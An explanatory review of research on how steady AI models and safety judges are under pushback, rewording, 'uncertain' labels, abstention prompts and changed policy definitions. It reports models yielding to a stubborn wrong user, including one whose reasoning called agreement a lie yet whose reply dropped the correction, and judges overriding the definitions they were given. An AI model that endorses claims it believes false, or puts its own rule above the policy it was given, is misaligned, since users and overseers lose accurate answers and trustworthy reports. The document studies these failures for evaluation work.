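Short tests can overstate how firmly a model holds its position. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a model played a stubborn user who was always wrong and argued for up to 25 turns. The target models, which included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had to defend a position rather than a risk label. They had to correct a false belief in 100 conversations and decline to endorse a stereotype in another 100. *SPINE* counted a collapse when the target model stated the user's claim as a general truth.

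| Model | False belief, by turn 5 | False belief, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model failed to state the correct position at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 decided which replies counted as collapses, including its own. A human annotator agreed with it on 88 of 100 replies.

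Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the steadiest judges in *Jagged Judges* but collapsed most often here. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and number of turns differ, but they are a reason not to assume that a model resists pushback equally well in every setting. The lower collapse rates for stereotypes may mean that models are less likely to abandon value judgments than factual claims, or that developers have trained them more heavily on discrimination.

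The user was always wrong and had no valid evidence, so none of these collapses was justified. For some models, researchers could also read the written reasoning, and Tang and colleagues found that it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In one conversation about whether traffic lights use weight sensors, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. If the written reasoning is roughly accurate in these cases, the model changed its reply without changing its assessment.

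## Are "uncertain" labels any steadier than "unsafe" ones?

A developer worried about labels flipping on borderline items can let the judge answer "uncertain" and send the items with that label to a person. This prevents many direct jumps between "safe" and "unsafe", but it gives the judge a second threshold that can move. In the advice study, most label changes between gain and loss wording were into or out of "uncertain".

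Researchers have hardly tested "uncertain" as a safety label. Most of the evidence comes from factual questions, where the nearest equivalent is "I don't know". How often models give that answer depends heavily on how the prompt offers it, so there is little reason to expect "uncertain" to be steadier than "unsafe".

### One label with two edges

A judge with three labels needs a lower threshold between "safe" and "uncertain" and an upper one between "uncertain" and "unsafe". If it puts the probability that a text is harmful at 0.35, the same estimate leads to the label "uncertain" when that label covers 0.3 to 0.7, but "safe" when "uncertain" covers only 0.4 to 0.6.

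The best thresholds depend on the cost of asking a person. Let a wrong label cost 1 in either direction and a review cost r. At a probability of harm p, the label "safe" costs p on average, "unsafe" costs 1 − p and "uncertain" costs r. "Uncertain" is therefore cheapest when

r < p < 1 − r

If a review is 30% as bad as a wrong label, "uncertain" is the best answer when the probability of "unsafe" is between 0.3 and 0.7. If a review is 40% as bad, the range is 0.4 to 0.6. An instruction such as "answer 'uncertain' if you are not sure" doesn't specify this ratio, r, so the judge has to choose both thresholds itself.

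In the earlier invented example, with an even mix of harmful and harmless items, narrowing the "uncertain" range from 0.3–0.7 to 0.4–0.6 cuts the share of "uncertain" labels from 33.2% to 16.2%. Half of the relabeled items become "safe" and half become "unsafe". The judge would therefore look stricter to someone who counted only the "unsafe" labels and more lenient to someone who counted only the "safe" ones.

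The share of items labeled "uncertain" can also stay almost the same while the labels of individual items change. If both thresholds fall by 0.1, so that "uncertain" covers 0.2 to 0.6, its share rises only from 33.2% to 34.2%, but 18% of the items get a different label.

### What "uncertain" means in safety work

A single probability of harm leaves out some reasons for doubt. In *AgentAuditor* (2025), experts labelled records of what AI agents had done, and marked a record "ambiguous" when the possible harm was minor or speculative, when people with different tolerance for risk could reasonably disagree, or when the log did not show what the agent intended or what happened. More information would reliably help only in the last case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a policy can define harmful content clearly and still leave a large zone where it is unclear whether content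 is harmful enough to remove. The meaning of an "uncertain" label depends on whether the prompt leads a judge to use it for missing facts or for a vague rule.

The safety classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a similar third label, "controversial". To find training examples for it, the developers trained strict and loose classifiers on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, then applied the label to items on which the two kinds disagreed. The label therefore covers items between a strict threshold and a loose one. The developers found that the training mixture moved the threshold, although their report is inconsistent about which mixture makes a classifier stricter.

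Users can count "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), and neither mode is better on every test set. On the ToxicChat test set, the largest version had an F1 score of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that are harmful. The two test sets evidently use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such a third label flips when the framing, persona or stakes change.

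### Identical choices, different probabilities

A model's label can stay the same while its underlying assessment changes. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, could observe both the label and the assessment in Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe. Like other decision models, Jev returns probabilities instead of text, and its choice is the most probable option. With two options, the threshold is therefore fixed at 50%, and a changed choice means the probabilities have changed.

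The researchers collected 41,500 responses between 30 September and 5 October 2026. One task offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value, with the outcomes worded as gains or as losses. The researchers used a classic version of the task from psychology and an edited version, and called Jev 250 times for each combination of version, wording and option order.

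In the edited version, Jev chose the certain outcome in all 1,000 calls. But the loss wording lowered the probability Jev gave the gamble by 14.2 percentage points (from about 34% to 20%) when the certain outcome came first, and by 7.1 points (from about 28% to 21%) when the gamble came first. The percentages in parentheses are inferred from Jev's published confidence scores.

A third label would have shown the difference between the gain and loss wordings. Suppose a developer's software reports "uncertain" whenever the leading option has a probability below 75%. Under the gain wording, the certain outcome averaged about 66% or 72%, depending on the order, so a typical call would produce "uncertain". Under the loss wording, it averaged about 80% or 79%, so a typical call would produce a firm choice. Imperatrice and colleagues give a similar example, in which a customer-service system acts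 alone at 80% or more and otherwise calls a person. A fall from 83% to 77% changes what the system does, even though the preferred option stays the same.

In the classic version, the loss wording had the opposite effect and raised the gamble's probability by 32 to 36 points. Still, 985 of 1,000 calls returned the certain outcome, because the gamble's probability had started at only about 5%.

The order of the options had a more visible effect in another task. Jev had to choose between two equally costly programmes, one that eliminated a single risk and one that prevented more harm overall. It chose the programme that prevented more harm in 99.6% of calls when that programme was listed last, but in only 65.6% when it was listed first. The average probability of that choice fell from 66.8% to 53.0%, a drop of 13.8 points. The loss wording had caused a slightly larger drop in the edited gamble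 without changing any choices. The order changed more choices here because the probability ended up close to 50%.

These results concern choices between options, not judgments of whether a text is harmful. Imperatrice and colleagues also used only one classic and one edited scenario for most biases, so the many repeated calls show precisely how Jev treats those prompts but not similar ones.

### Does a repeated answer mean a confident one?

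Jev made the same choice 1,000 times in the edited gamble, yet its average confidence was only 32% to 60%, on a scale where 0% means an even split between the two options. A choice repeats whenever random variation is too small to push the assessment across the threshold, even if the assessment is close to it. Repetition therefore doesn't show how the label would respond to a new wording, which can move the assessment much further than random variation does.

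For models that write text, two other measures of confidence are the probability the model assigns to its answer, which researchers can read from its output scores, and the confidence it states when asked. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. Across four models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was worse at predicting whether an answer was right, but each measure helped predict when a model would decline to answer.

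In an earlier experiment, reported in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitude of cities, then asked again without showing its first answer or adding any information. The model changed its answer less often when its initial confidence was higher. Part of this relationship is built in, because the confidence came from the output probabilities, which also determine how often the model picks each answer. The confidence a model states has no such built-in link to whether it repeats its answer.

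### Offering "I don't know" changes how often models use it

Kumaran and colleagues (2026) also estimated the confidence level below which GPT-4o tends to decline to answer. They recorded its confidence on each question, then asked again with an option to decline and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. It was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. The shift from declining to answering was gradual, and a 10-point rise in confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline.

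When the prompt named a threshold, GPT-4o followed it only loosely. With a stated threshold of 46%, it declined half the time even when it was 80% confident. The same instruction hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the instruction and used the most effective one for their main test. Gemma's results with that prompt therefore show that it can respond to a stated threshold, but not that it would respond to an ordinary instruction.

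Other models responded far more to the offer of an abstention than to the stated threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on 500 factual questions. The prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being correct was below 75%. On average, they abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

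These rates were already so high that they had little room to increase. But without the extra line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires. Two paraphrases of the rule produced rates of 35% and 10% at the same stated threshold. On about 40% of the items, one model version was inconsistent across thresholds, for example declining a question at a lower threshold but answering it at a higher one. Some of these reversals could be due to random variation or to the stated threshold changing the model's confidence.

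*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 29% when it was told it could say "I don't know" if uncertain. Llama 3 8B, given the same permission, answered almost none. The researchers then made the models guess wherever they had abstained. GPT-5 mini had withheld 87.7% of its wrong answers, but also 53.2% of its right ones. A fuller prompt asked the model to state its confidence, listed principles of honesty and announced payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. With that prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 63.6% of its wrong answers and 19.2% of its right ones.

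If withholding a wrong answer counts as a hit and withholding a right one as a false alarm, these rates give a d-prime of 1.08 for the simple permission and 1.22 for the fuller prompt. The criterion c rises from −0.62 to 0.26. The change of prompt therefore mainly affected how readily the model abstained, and only slightly affected how well it identified its errors.

Adding an answer option can have a similar effect, even without an instruction to use it. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Three models, including GPT-5.4-nano, chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Unrelated words such as "Cerulean" were chosen nearly as often, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. The extra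 option had little effect on questions that already offered four choices.

When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on. The researchers conclude that the abstentions reflect a bias rather than an inability. But guessing alone would give 50%. If the models knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, they knew only about a third, so much of the doubt may have been genuine.

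### Penalties for wrong answers

The confidence threshold for answering a question should depend on how bad each kind of error is, as it should for a risk label. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds λ / (1 + λ). For a penalty of 100 points, that threshold is about 99%.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 on exam, science and maths questions. The models' stated confidence changed little, and they kept answering almost every question. On a very hard exam, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 67% and scored −0.54, rescaled for the size of the penalty. If software had applied the formula to the model's stated confidence to decide when to abstain, the score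 would have been −0.09. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

This conflicts with the medical experiment, in which some reasoning models followed stated costs closely. The difference in tasks may matter, because both medical options were ordinary recommendations, while abstaining means giving no answer. Wang and colleagues also gave no reward for abstaining. Zong and colleagues found that an announced reward for abstaining was the strongest part of their prompt, and Moon suggests that offering a reward matters more than its size.

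Models given the same prompt differ greatly in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), abstention rates on the same science questions ranged from 0% (ChatGPT 5.6 Terra) to 63% (ChatGPT Astra) across eight current models. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one, which makes abstaining the right response, raised the rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. If "uncertain" safety labels behave similarly, changing the judge model could affect the number of "uncertain" labels more than changing the texts would.

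### Confidence under rewording and criticism

Stated confidence is fairly stable when only the request for it changes. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a score between 0 and 1 on 100 queries, in two equivalent ways, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports average robustness scores (higher means steadier confidence) of 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. Smaller models were less steady, especially when they had to choose a phrase instead of a number. But correlations don't detect a uniform rise in confidence, which could move many items out of the "uncertain" range.

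Criticism has a larger effect when it comes with a competing answer. In the 2025 latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B that another model, which they had made up, had answered the question and was right a stated percentage of the time. Gemma's confidence in its first answer fell 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify when the other model supposedly disagreed, but rose only 1.1 times as much as justified when it supposedly agreed.

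Suppose a judge is 80% sure a text is harmful, and a source that is right 70% of the time says it is not. By Bayes' rule, the judge's confidence should fall to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 37%. If "uncertain" covers 40% to 60%, the correct update leaves the label at "unsafe", while the exaggerated one changes it straight to "safe", skipping "uncertain".

Gemma also changed its answers in response to uninformative advice. A source that is right half the time provides no information about a question with two options. Yet when such a source disagreed and Gemma could not see its first answer, the model changed more than half of the answers in which its initial confidence was below 77%. Averaged over all stated accuracies, Gemma changed 85.0% of its answers after opposing advice when its first answer was hidden, and 39.2% when it was visible. Showing a judge its earlier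 verdict in an appeal system could therefore affect the outcome as much as the objection itself.

A short remark before a question may raise a model's stated confidence, whether or not the remark is critical. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested critical, approving and irrelevant remarks on three small models. All three kinds of remark raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its link to their internal probabilities. Since irrelevant remarks also had this effect, the models were probably not responding to the criticism itself.

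Pressure can also make a model decline to answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models evidence that did not settle a factual question. When a user insisted on a claim, abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen3.5, but hardly changed for Gemma. When the claim instead appeared as a confident earlier reply from the assistant, Gemma's abstention fell by 31.9 points. The insisting user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so replying that it could not may have been accurate. If a model changed a disputed risk label from "unsafe" to "uncertain", the change would be similarly hard to interpret, because the model could be deferring to the user, judging the harm to be lower or correctly reporting that the evidence is incomplete.

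## Do labels change when the definition or the facts change?

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and keep a label that ought to change. Suppose a school changes its safety judge's instructions to define any mention of gambling as unsafe, but the judge still labels poker lessons safe. Recent experiments found this mistake in many judges, including some from model families whose labels flip when a prompt is merely reworded.

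### Good and bad reasons to change a label

In the simple threshold model, a well-behaved judge labels an item unsafe when

x(item, facts) > t(definition, costs)

New facts can change the assessed harm, x. A new definition can change which content counts as harm, or how much harm the label requires, t. Being told how serious an error would be can also change t. Nothing else belongs in the formula, so the label should not change with synonyms, the order of the options, the other items in a batch or the user's annoyance.

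Some influences should affect a label only in certain cases. A persona should affect it if it represents real readers but not if it is only a job title, and an objection should affect it if it adds a fact or an argument.

A bad judge can look good if an experiment tests only whether its labels respond to relevant changes, or only whether they stay the same under irrelevant ones. A judge that calls everything safe never changes its label when the prompt is reworded, and a judge that follows every cue will also follow a new definition. Most experiments on risk labels have tested irrelevant changes. These include Zhang's twelve prompts, the reversed questions of Hwang and colleagues and the scripted challenges in *Jagged Judges*, although some arguments in the challenges were relevant. The experiments on medical referrals and code review tested relevant changes by varying the consequences of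 the decision.

### New definitions of "unsafe"

Alloula and colleagues tested whether judges follow a changed definition, a property they call steerability. Ten of their 13 judges were general models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The other three, Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, were trained specifically to classify safety. The judges labelled 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, 194 English requests that mention recent slang or events, and 1,000 items from SORRY-Bench, a public test of whether models refuse unsafe requests. In some runs they judged the request alone, and in others they judged a model's answer to it.

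The base definition covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. Child exploitation always counts as severe, but neutral information on the other subjects is safe. Two variants change this definition. Variant A makes everything about self-harm safe and everything about sex unsafe. Variant B makes any mention of the five subjects unsafe, so even a request for self-harm support resources should be labeled "unsafe". For SORRY-Bench, which has different categories, each variant exempts two of four topics.

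On the multilingual requests, the judges changed about 5% of their labels on average, although the new definitions required changing more than 15%. Removing the definition changed accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. Alloula and colleagues conclude that judges mostly apply a boundary learned in training, which happens to resemble the base definition.

Comparing 5% with 15% somewhat exaggerates how rigid the labels are. A judge that had already labelled a neutral question about sex unsafe, contrary to the base definition, can comply with variant A without changing its label. Measuring accuracy under the new definition avoids this problem. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share correct among safe items and the share correct among unsafe ones, so guessing scores 50%. For the rows marked "1 or 2", the researchers left any mention of safety out of the prompt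 and asked the judge to sort items into category 1 or 2 by the same rules.

| Definition and labels | Multilingual, requests | Multilingual, answers | Recent slang, requests | Recent slang, answers | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, safe or unsafe | 67.2 | 72.6 | 66.4 | 65.7 | 78.2 |
| Base, 1 or 2 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 67.5 | 63.8 | 78.1 |
| Variant A, safe or unsafe | 57.5 | 68.9 | 62.5 | 66.8 | 80.2 |
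| Variant A, 1 or 2 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 64.3 | 69.0 | 82.7 |
| Variant B, safe or unsafe | 54.1 | 68.4 | 63.4 | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| Variant B, 1 or 2 | 55.9 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 69.4 | 76.9 |

Judges most clearly failed to adapt on the multilingual requests, where accuracy fell by 9.7 points under variant A and 13.1 under variant B. Accuracy fell less elsewhere, and under variant A it rose slightly in two of the five columns. It is therefore too strong to say that judges in general do not adapt.

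Hiding the subject more than doubled the number of labels that changed on the multilingual requests. Under variant A, it also raised accuracy on these requests from 57.5% to 68.1%, the same as under the base definition. So the judges could apply the new rule, but did so less when the labels were called "safe" and "unsafe". The disguised prompt also lays out the rules more plainly, with a separate line for each category, but this probably isn't the whole explanation, because the clearer layout made little difference under the base definition. More changes did not always mean better labels. When the judges assessed multilingual answers under variant B, hiding the subject lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing.

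A test with a deliberately absurd definition of "unsafe" supports the idea that training makes it harder for models to apply a new definition. Alloula and colleagues defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe, then gave the judges 240 texts about football, swimming, photosynthesis and other harmless subjects. Most judges labelled more than 95% of the texts correctly. Llama Guard and Nemotron did notably worse, perhaps because their safety training tied them more closely to one meaning of "unsafe".

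The researchers also applied the sports definition to the multilingual requests. Many of these are harmful, but none mentions sport, so all should have been labelled safe. Most judges did this, but the two Claude models mislabelled 15% to 35% of the requests, and Tiny Aya and Nemotron mislabelled more than 15%. On the ordinary variants too, GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. A developer may want a chatbot that won't call encouragement of self-harm safe, whatever its instructions say, but it is an error for a judge to override the definition it is given when it is supposed to measure compliance with someone else's policy.

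### Facts about the text and facts about the reader

New facts had a larger effect than new definitions when the judge was unlikely to know those facts already. Alloula and colleagues added short notes explaining the slang or events mentioned in the requests. On the English set, which uses expressions from after July 2024, the notes raised the F1 score by 0.06 on average. Command A's score rose by 0.19, while Qwen3's fell slightly. On the multilingual set, the notes did not consistently help, probably because most judges already knew the regional terms.

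One request mentions paying a neighbour's child for something called "LeBron". According to the note, the basketball player's name is a euphemism for a sexual act, which makes a puzzling request abusive. With the note, 38% of labels changed. Another request asks why people online keep saying "learn Chinese", which is an insult for underperforming athletes, according to its note. No label changed for this request. Keeping the label was probably right, because the request seems harmless with or without the note, though the researchers present the case as insensitivity to context.

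Notes from other requests flipped fewer labels than the correct notes and did not significantly lower performance. However, the judges that changed the most labels after correct notes also tended to change the most after irrelevant ones. Worked examples in the prompt barely improved performance. Swapping the examples' labels had little effect on most judges' performance, although it reduced the average F1 score on SORRY-Bench from 0.69 to 0.57.

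The relevant facts may be about the reader rather than the text. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, collected advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on general questions about health and personal finance, such as how to start saving. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each piece of advice from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a profile and once for each user.

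| Advice | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

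For highly vulnerable users, the score for the same advice fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). One profile describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan, and the answer recommended eating less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. It mentioned disordered eating only in a closing line about when to see a professional. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse in this user. Since the expected harm is greater, the lower score doesn't show that the threshold is unsteady.

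The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The prompt that included the profile also included a note that users with many constraints "may score 1 point lower than framework suggests", and that those with strong resources may score a point higher. If o3 had taken off the full point every time, the profile itself would account for a drop of only 0.8 to 1.2 points. The medium-vulnerability users are a better test of the profile's effect because the prompt allowed no such adjustment for them. Their scores fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points for health advice but hardly at all for finance. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against human experts, and they say the exact values depend on the judge, the prompt and the scale.

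They also tested whether users could close the gap by describing themselves. They added one, three or five details from the profile to each question and collected new answers. The details were either those that professionals considered most relevant or those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists overlapped heavily, and the choice between them made no significant difference.

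When the question included the five most relevant details, the gap for highly vulnerable users shrank from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 for financial advice, and from 2.1–2.2 to 1.3–1.4 for health advice. These users' scores with the full profile rose from about 3 to almost 4, so the answers themselves had become somewhat safer, but a judge that saw only the conversation would still have overrated their safety.

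o3 responded strongly to the profiles, while the judges of Alloula and colleagues kept most of their labels when they received notes. The instructions may explain part of the difference. o3 had to work through the user's finances, health and family before scoring, whereas the other judges had to answer with a label and no explanation. Neither study varied this.

### The same judges under both kinds of change

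*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* comes closest to testing both halves of the standard. The researchers had language models judge whether records of AI agents' actions complied with a written safety policy. They then replaced the policy with rewordings that three annotators had certified as equivalent, or replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. For example, the strict version forbids "any violation", while the lenient one forbids only "clear and significant violations".

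The table shows the percentage of verdicts that flipped. The two middle columns exclude the flips expected from repetition, so they can be negative.

| Judge | Prompt repeated | Equivalent rewording | "Must not" becomes "should avoid" | Strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 70.5 |
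| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 59.0 |

Of the 516 labels that changed between the strict and the lenient policy, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as expected if the threshold follows the stated policy.

Even for Gemini, the least steady judge, switching the policy from strict to lenient flipped more than four times as many verdicts as rewording it without changing its meaning, after subtracting noise from both. For this switch, the paper's figures contradict its claim that judges respond to real policy changes and empty rewordings "with comparable strength". The two figures for Gemini are close only if every malformed reply counts as a flip, which raises the figure for rewordings to 26.6%.

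The claim better fits the smaller change, from "must not" to "should avoid". This change weakens the policy, but it flipped about as few verdicts as rewordings that kept the meaning the same. These judges apparently respond to an explicit statement of how serious a violation must be, but not to a softer verb.

It is also unclear whether the threshold moved by the right amount. Each record in the main set has a strict and a lenient human label, and the researchers chose their sample so that the two labels differ for half the records. If the 200 records used for the policy switch had the same mix, about half of the verdicts should have flipped. DeepSeek flipped 70.5% and Claude Haiku 32.0%, so DeepSeek's threshold may have moved too far and Claude Haiku's not far enough, though the annotators' standards may have differed from those in the two policies.

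The unwanted flips look less like threshold shifts. A small shift in threshold should mainly affect borderline cases, but equivalent rewordings flipped clear cases about as often as cases overall. For DeepSeek, they flipped 3.7% of verdicts on clear cases and 3.6% overall, beyond the flips that repetition alone produced. The most disruptive rewording for DeepSeek and Claude Haiku moved the policy's exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the beginning. It flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts and 6.4% of Claude Haiku's beyond noise, perhaps because exceptions look more important when they come first.

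In one of the paper's examples, an agent correctly refused an illegal request. A judge labeled the refusal unsafe every time under the original policy, then safe after the policy's exceptions were moved. The researchers count this as a measurement failure. The label changed for no good reason, although the second label seems to be correct.

Irrelevant details such as version numbers and notes from a review committee flipped another 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe". These figures apparently include noise, but noise alone would not favour one direction so strongly. Perhaps the details make a policy look more official and therefore stricter.

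GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the five judges, did best. Equivalent rewordings caused no flips beyond noise, and the lenient policy moved its verdicts in only one direction. The paper still rates it "fragile" because 31% of its flips occurred on clear cases under equivalent rewordings. But that measure does not subtract noise, and this judge changed 6.3% of its verdicts when the prompt stayed the same, so the rating reflects random variation at least as much as sensitivity to wording. Steadiness may also depend on the policy, since GPT-5.4 mini was the steadiest of the four smaller judges under one policy and the least steady under another.

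Alloula and colleagues ran a weaker test of whether labels stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes. They had a model reword their prompt in three ways without changing the definition, and most judges' accuracy stayed the same. But accuracy can stay the same while individual labels change, if as many become wrong as become right, and they report no flip rate for this test.

### How can a judge be both rigid and unstable?

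The two papers seem to disagree about whether judges follow a new definition, possibly because they tested different changes. The lenient policy allowed more of the same kinds of harm, and was tested on a sample chosen to contain many disputed cases. Variant A contradicted what most models learn about self-harm, and variant B called neutral information unsafe. Judges may follow a new threshold for harm more readily than a definition that conflicts with their training. This is only a plausible reading, because the judges and the material also differed.

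The same judge can be both rigid and unstable. In the earlier invented example, suppose a new definition requires the threshold to fall from 0.75 to 0.25, which should flip 14.8% of labels in an even mix of items. A judge that moves its threshold only a third of the way flips 5.0%, so it looks rigid. If an official-sounding heading lowers the same judge's threshold by the same amount, it also flips 5.0% of labels when it should flip none, so the judge looks unstable. A remark that moves the threshold equally far in the other direction would cancel the new definition's effect.

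Making this judge less responsive to everything would reduce the second error but increase the first. Alloula and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their notes: judges that responded more to useful information also responded more to useless information. Steerability was not significantly correlated with a judge's response to notes or with its agreement with human labels, so a good score on an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence that a judge will follow a new policy.

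Some developers now train models to respond to changes in a policy's substance but not in its presentation. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models that check the actions of AI agents against rules supplied by the user. The training data include policy changes that should alter the verdict and reordered and renumbered rules that should not. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach to images. It pairs one image with two policies, one that permits it and one that blocks it, and shuffles the order and names of the rules. The pairs are meant to stop a model from blocking an image whenever something risky is visible, even when the policy allows it.

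## Can the threshold behind a label be measured or fixed?

Most people who use a judge can't retrain it, but they can estimate its threshold by testing it on texts of known severity, such as texts that several people have rated. At each severity level, they record the share of texts that the judge labels "unsafe". The estimated threshold is the level at which that share passes 50%. Repeating the test on the same texts with a different prompt wording, persona or stakes statement shows whether the estimate moves.

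### Five levels of severity

Suppose a developer has 100 texts at each of five levels, and the share labelled unsafe at level s follows the curve

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − τ)))

Here τ is the 50% point and a sets how steeply the curve rises. The table shows invented percentages labelled unsafe for four wordings. Wording B raises the threshold by one level and changes nothing else, C makes the judge noisier, and D makes the judge withdraw 30% of its "unsafe" labels regardless of severity.

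| Severity | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 11.9 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 26.9 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 11.9 | 50.0 | 35.0 |
| 4 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 61.7 |
| 5 | 98.2 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 68.7 |
| All texts | 50.0 | 30.4 | 50.0 | 35.0 |

The 50% point is level 3 under wording A and level 4 under B. The totals for B and D are similar, but the curves differ. Under B, the judge still labels most of the worst texts unsafe, while under D that share cannot exceed 70%. D also moves the 50% point to about 3.5, although the threshold has not changed. The developer therefore has to look at the whole curve.

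With 100 texts at a level, chance typically moves a share near 50% by about 5 percentage points. Wording A's curve rises by about 50 percentage points per level there, so the estimate of where it crosses 50% has an error of roughly a tenth of a level. The estimate also depends on who rated the texts, and it would be the same whether the judge had a higher threshold or assessed every text as milder.

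### Separating the threshold from a preference for "no"

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fitted such curves to 44 open models, though not for risk labels. Each question describes a situation, such as a very dry room, and asks whether it is wise to use a certain tool, such as a humidifier. A rule scores how much closer the tool brings the situation to normal, from −3 to 3, and the right answer is "yes" when the score is above zero.

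The researchers could locate the 50% point well for 21 models that answered without reasoning first. For 18 of them it lay above zero, so they said "yes" less often than the rule warrants. To check whether these models simply preferred the word "no", the researchers also asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" If the threshold is τ and the preference for "no" is b, the original question has its 50% point at τ + b and the reversed one at τ − b. The average of the two points gives the threshold, and half the difference gives the preference. Of the 16 models tested this way, the preference explained most of the apparent caution in four, while the other twelve were still cautious after it was subtracted.

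The same calculation works for risk labels. Suppose a judge answers "yes" half the time at level 4 when asked "is it unsafe?" and at level 3 when asked "is it safe?". Its threshold is then 3.5, and its preference for "no" shifts each 50% point by half a level. That shift could also occur because "safe" and "unsafe" are not exact opposites.

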